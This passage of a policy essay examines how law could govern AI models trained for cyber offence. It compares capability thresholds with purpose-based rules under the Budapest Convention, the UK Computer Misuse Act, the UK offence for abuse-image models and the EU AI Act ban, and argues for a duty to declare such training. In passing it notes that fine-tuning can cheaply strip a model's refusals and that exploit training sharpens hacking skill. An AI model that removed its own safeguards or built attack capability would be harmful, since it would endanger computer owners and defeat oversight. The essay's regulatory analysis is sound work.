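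Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records that the Commerce Department terminated the directive on 30 June. It is unclear how much access, if any, Anthropic had restored before then.

Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The reported terms restricted who could use the models, but did not require Anthropic to stop training, remove a skill or delete any parameters. The ban on foreign employees could have slowed research indirectly, but Anthropic could have trained a model even better at hacking during those 18 days without breaching the order as reported. Whether Anthropic had intended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be good at hacking played no reported part in the case.

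### The same safeguards for plan and accident

The best argument for capability thresholds is that the damage a model can do doesn't depend on why it has the skill. As the invented audit showed, a regulator can't infer the developer's aim from even a very high cyber score. If safeguards depended on proof of purpose, the regulator would have to keep investigating while the model was in use. A threshold would require the same safeguards immediately. It would also cover a model like Mythos Preview, whose cyber skill Anthropic says was incidental.

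But equal treatment ignores useful information about why a developer trained its model. Suppose two companies' models get the same cyber score. One company trained its model on thousands of break-in exercises and has budgeted for more, while the other wanted a better programmer. The models need similar safeguards today, but the first company's next model is more likely to cross the next threshold, and that company can more easily change course. I would keep the threshold as the trigger and require developers to tell the regulator about any targeted training for cyber offence. Reporting this would take developers little work, and evaluators working inside a company could check it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under a voluntary White House accord, though these need not cover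 the purpose of its training.

Thresholds can also take effect too late, because a test can only find a skill that already exists. The Hugging Face break-in was a worse problem, because the attempt to measure the danger caused some of the harm. Safeguards during development are a partial answer, and OpenAI's experience suggests they need to be in place well before a model is formally classified as Critical.

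*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers another reply for models that customers use over the internet: small-scale misuse will probably appear before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is reasonable for most customers, but it doesn't help if someone steals the parameters or the developer has published them.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI may have more occasions to use the clause as open models catch up.

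OpenAI has since proposed that the whole industry act earlier. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports its suggestion that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

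Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity is the pretraining objective in another form, so it should track general progress fairly well. It would be a poor way to detect a model trained specifically for cyber offence, because further training on exploits can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity. To detect such a model, those would need to include cyber tests repeated after every round of specialised training.

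## Rules triggered by what a model was made for

Capability thresholds apply whether or not the developer intended the model to have the skill, but criminal law on hacking tools usually takes the maker's purpose into account. Someone who makes a program for a break-in can commit an offence even if the program barely works, while a professional security tester can lawfully make a very powerful one. Most of these laws are older than today's AI models, but their wording is often broad enough to cover them.

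### The Budapest Convention on hacking tools

The Budapest Convention of 2001, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), obliges the states that join it to make certain acts crimes in their own law. Article 6 deals with tools. It covers anyone who produces, sells, imports or distributes a device or program, obtains one for use, or otherwise makes one available, if:

- the device or program is "designed or adapted primarily" for committing an offence;
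- the offence is breaking into a computer, intercepting private data, damaging data or seriously hindering a computer system;
- the person acts intentionally and without right; and
- the person intends somebody to use the tool for such an offence.

Article 6 also covers possessing such a tool with the same intent. It excludes liability where the purpose is not to commit an offence, such as authorised testing or protecting a computer.

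The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could almost never prove that a tool was made only for that. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on intent alone. They expected "primarily" to exclude most dual-use tools.

The word "primarily" is the main difficulty in applying Article 6 to a model. Suppose a criminal takes a large open-weight model and trains it on a few thousand break-in exercises. Nearly all of the model's training was general, so one could argue that it is still primarily a general tool. But Article 6 also covers adapted tools, and the only purpose of this adaptation was crime. I think the second reading is better, though apparently no court has ruled on it.

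Article 6 doesn't cover tools for fraud, so a model trained only to write scam emails would fall outside it, although the convention separately covers helping someone commit computer fraud. States can opt out of all of Article 6 except the part on selling or distributing passwords and access codes. The United States, home to most frontier developers, has opted out for tools meant to damage data or hinder systems. Russia and China have not joined the convention.

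### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

An offence under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act depends on what the person intended or believed, and British law has no "primarily" test.

| What the person does with the article | What the person intends or believes |
|---|---|
| Makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply it | Intends someone to use it to commit a computer misuse offence, or to help commit one |
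| Supplies or offers to supply it | Believes that someone is likely to use it in that way |
| Obtains it | Intends to use it in that way, or to pass it on for such use |

An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, so a model's parameters plainly count. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Training a model can therefore be a crime before any attack takes place, even if the model is weak. If the seller of WormGPT had trained it to break into computers, section 3A could have applied, even though the model was far too weak to reach any developer's capability threshold.

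The offence of supplying an article in the belief that someone is likely to misuse it is more worrying for legitimate developers, because it doesn't require a criminal purpose. If each of n people who receive a model has an independent chance q of using it for a crime, then

$$P(\text{at least one crime})=1-(1-q)^n$$

If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing a model, the chance that at least one will do so is negligible with a single customer but over 99.99% with 100,000 downloads. On a literal reading of the Act, anyone who publishes a capable open-weight model could therefore be committing an offence. Prosecutors are unlikely to apply it that broadly, because Crown Prosecution Service guidance tells them to consider whether the maker developed the article for crime and whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes. However, this guidance gives publishers weaker protection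 than an exemption in the Act would.

Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has no express exemption for testing, so testers rely on the definition of the underlying crime. Under section 1, access is an offence only if it is unauthorised and the person knows it. A tester whom a bank has hired to attack its website has authorisation and so commits no offence. But a researcher who gets into a stranger's server to warn the owner does commit one, even with a good motive, and a model built for that research could be an illegal article.

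### Britain's offence for models that make abuse images

One kind of training that enables misuse is already a crime in the UK. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. Possessing or supplying such a thing, which can be a program, electronic information or a service, is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years, and company directors who agree to the offence can also be guilty.

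According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the reason was that offenders were retraining ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the retrained models. These models were legal even though the images were illegal.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it came into force that June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police by the law firm DWF. The official text marks section 72 as not yet in force.

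The words "for use for" make the offence depend on purpose. A general image model that someone could misuse was not made for that use, and the government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". But the Act contains no such exemption, and it doesn't require abuse images to be the main purpose. It is unclear how a court would treat someone who adapted a model for pornography in general, knowing that it readily produced images of children.

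The Act is stricter about possession than the hacking laws are. Someone who has such a model must prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it, or rely on another defence, such as investigating crime. Other organisations that want to test these models need the government's permission. This is easier to justify here than in security, because a model made to produce abuse images has almost no legitimate users.

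An amendment in the House of Lords would have gone further and placed duties on general developers. The text, in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), would have required providers of online services, including large language models, to assess the risk that people would use their service to create abuse images, and to report any risk within two working days. Section 72 as enacted has no such duty.

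### The EU's ban and general models

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deals with general models directly. It amends the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that systems already on the market get no exemption.

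A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system whose intended purpose is to make this material. Even without that purpose, a provider breaks the ban if the system's design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make the material.

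The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A regulator can therefore rely on an advertisement and does not have to prove what the provider privately intended. A provider that does not state the purpose may escape that part of the ban, but could still be liable for lacking safeguards.

The EU ban does not cover training. Under its recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, and a provider becomes liable when it puts the system on the market or into service. A person who retrains a model to generate abuse images but never uses or releases it would not break the EU ban, but could be guilty of the British offence once section 72 is in force.

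It is also unclear how much modification is "significant". Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals, so how much the original developer of an open model has to worry about will depend largely on the answer. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

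Enforcement has started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators.

If the EU wrote a similar ban for hacking, its rule on intimate images of adults would be a closer comparison than its rule on images of child abuse. An image of child abuse is wrong whoever makes it, while an exploit may be used in a crime or a security test. Intimate images of adults are lawful if the person shown consents, much as an attack on a network is lawful if the network's owner consents. The EU expects a system intended for intimate images to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating consent. A company selling an attack model could similarly have to collect proof that the target's owner had agreed.

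### What the weapons conventions add

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons also depend on purpose, and they cover materials that have many peaceful uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

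The reference to types and quantities lets inspectors check a factory's stated purpose. If a factory claims to make pesticide, they can ask why it needs so much of a particular ingredient. An auditor could check training tasks in the same way. A company that claims to be training a model to repair software should be able to explain why thousands of exercises reward spreading ransomware and none reward writing a patch.

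Both treaties prohibit developing the banned weapons and helping anyone else to do so, though neither mentions AI models, and a model is not itself a toxic chemical or a germ. A state that trained a model to design nerve agents for its army would almost certainly break the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it is untested whether the training alone would count as development.

In a 2022 experiment, Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed the goal of a drug-design model from avoiding toxicity to seeking it. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers' purpose seems to have been permitted, since they made none of the molecules and published a warning, but a weapons programme could have run the same experiment for a prohibited purpose.

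There is no equivalent treaty for cyberattacks. Nearly every government has agreed that nobody should use chemical weapons, but many run hacking operations and regard their own as legitimate. A treaty that banned training models for attack would have to define which attacks it covered.

### Four cases

The table applies the hacking laws and the weapons conventions to four kinds of model. It uses UK law where national laws differ.

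| Case | Clearly covered | Clearly excluded | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer's restricted model for defenders | Supplying a customer whom the developer believes is likely to commit computer crimes with it | Building it for defence and authorised tests | How much suspicion amounts to belief |
| A security firm's testing model | Building it for attacks the firm knows are unauthorised | Building it for attacks the target's owner has approved | Publishing the parameters for anyone to use |
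| A criminal's retrained open model | Retraining it for break-ins or selling it for them | The original developer, if it neither intended the crimes nor believed them likely | Publishing an "uncensored" version with no stated purpose |
| A state's offensive programme | Making chemical or biological weapons with the model's help | Training for hacking that the state's own law authorises | Contractors that work for several governments |

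OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber belongs to the first case because OpenAI built it for authorised work, so neither Article 6 nor the British offence of making an article should apply. Daybreak's identity checks and monitoring also make it harder to argue that OpenAI believed a particular customer was likely to commit a crime. OpenAI's legal position would be much worse if it kept serving a customer after its monitoring showed that the customer was likely to commit one.

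A security firm has similar protection while it keeps its model to itself. Commercial testing tools can be misused after they are released. Criminals have used unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, a program for simulating attacks, for years. Its owner, Fortra, and Microsoft went to court together in 2023 to shut down servers that ran such copies. Fortra was a victim of this misuse, but a firm that published its model for anyone to download would find it harder to claim to be a victim.

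These rules are easiest to apply to the criminal's model, although the police must first find the criminal. They are harder to apply to an "uncensored" model, because the person who removed its refusals may have wanted it to write violent fiction. The change makes the model more willing to do almost everything, including hacking, but prosecutors would find it difficult to show that the purpose was primarily crime. In Britain, they could instead try to show that the person supplied the model believing that someone was likely to use it for hacking.

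A state can authorise its own hacking, and the Budapest Convention doesn't criminalise lawful government activity. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The country that is attacked can still apply its own criminal law. The United States has charged Chinese and Russian officers with hacking, though few of them will stand trial. Contractors face more legal risk. In 2024 an American court held NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company that sells to governments, liable for hacking through WhatsApp. That ruling concerned attacks and doesn't settle whether building a model for a government customer would be unlawful.

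### The case for a specific rule

Existing law covers the worst conduct, at least in Britain. But it mostly applies after the police have found a suspect, and it gives regulators no information about who is training models for attack. Coverage also varies by country, because governments can opt out of much of Article 6. A specific rule could take one of three forms.

*A ban* would prohibit training or adapting a model to make it useful for unauthorised attacks. In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act already covers this, so a ban would add little beyond a longer prison sentence. It would add more in countries without such an offence.

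*A licensing rule* would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model for offensive work. In 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a similar framework for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they were general-purpose or intended for use in cybersecurity, biological or chemical engineering, or nuclear development. The framework, which did not become law, would have required developers to notify an oversight body before training and obtain a licence before release.

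*A duty to declare* would allow the training but require the developer to report it to a regulator. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included such a duty for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so even a fairly small model could require a report because of the type of data it was trained on. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a similar duty that has lasted longer, requiring countries to declare certain lawful chemical activities and accept inspections.

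Apparently nobody has yet proposed a detailed bill aimed specifically at training models for cyber offence, but the politics of the EU's image ban may suggest what to expect. According to UA.News, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak initiated that ban. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Ireland supported adding a ban, while Finland opposed new prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the package. Finland's objection, which was about timing and predictability, would apply to almost any addition to a bill that companies were waiting for.

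### Four objections

Defenders need the same training, but the law already handles many dual-use tools with tests of purpose and permission. For example, after Germany's version of Article 6 took effect in 2007, some researchers took their tools offline for fear of prosecution. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the offence did not cover ordinary dual-use programs, and that there had to be some objective sign of a criminal purpose.

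A reply based on the maker's purpose is weaker once a model leaves the maker's control, because its parameters can be copied without limit and later users may not share the maker's aims. A rule on training would therefore also need a rule on supply, like the one in section 3A.

**The rule would harm security research.** Critics have evidence for this objection. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, added software for operating and delivering intrusion tools to its list. When the United States proposed rules in 2015 to implement this change, Google warned that they would damage security research and that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences. The US government reconsidered, and in 2017 the group exempted much of the work of reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. In Britain the CyberUp campaign,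 which security companies support, has long argued that the Computer Misuse Act puts honest researchers at risk and needs a statutory defence.

This objection is strong against a broad licence, which would mainly burden students and small firms if it covered work as cheap as the privilege-escalation experiment. It is much weaker against a short declaration from the few companies that train frontier models.

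**A developer's intent can be hard to prove.** Criminals often reveal theirs in their advertising. A large company's intent is harder to prove because the best evidence is in its internal records and messages. The hypothetical audit described earlier gave a 66% chance of targeted training. That might satisfy a civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, but it is far too low for a criminal conviction. The audit also doesn't show whether the training was for defence or for harm.

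A duty to declare listed kinds of training avoids most of this problem. The regulator could use training records to prove that a company carried out such training without reporting it, and would not have to prove a criminal purpose.

If the rule relied on a company's own labels, the company could avoid it by calling the work general coding. The rule should instead describe the tasks it covers, for example any that reward a model for gaining access that the target system is meant to prevent. It should apply whatever share of all training tasks they make up. If companies had to declare offensive tasks only when these exceeded 1% of the total, a company with two million tasks could include almost 20,000 offensive ones without declaring them, far more than it took to improve the CTF-Dojo models.

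Even a well-drafted purpose rule would miss offensive skill that comes from general coding, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview's did. A company might also avoid offensive tasks to escape the paperwork. A purpose rule would therefore have to supplement capability thresholds rather than replace them.

Alongside the thresholds, a duty to declare this kind of training still seems the best first step for frontier developers. Governments could wait to require a licence until the declarations showed how much of this training there is. Criminals would declare nothing, and governments would probably exempt their own programmes. The duty would therefore mostly produce information about companies that already intend to obey the law, but those companies also train the strongest models. I would also extend Britain's offence of making tools for computer crime to countries that lack one.
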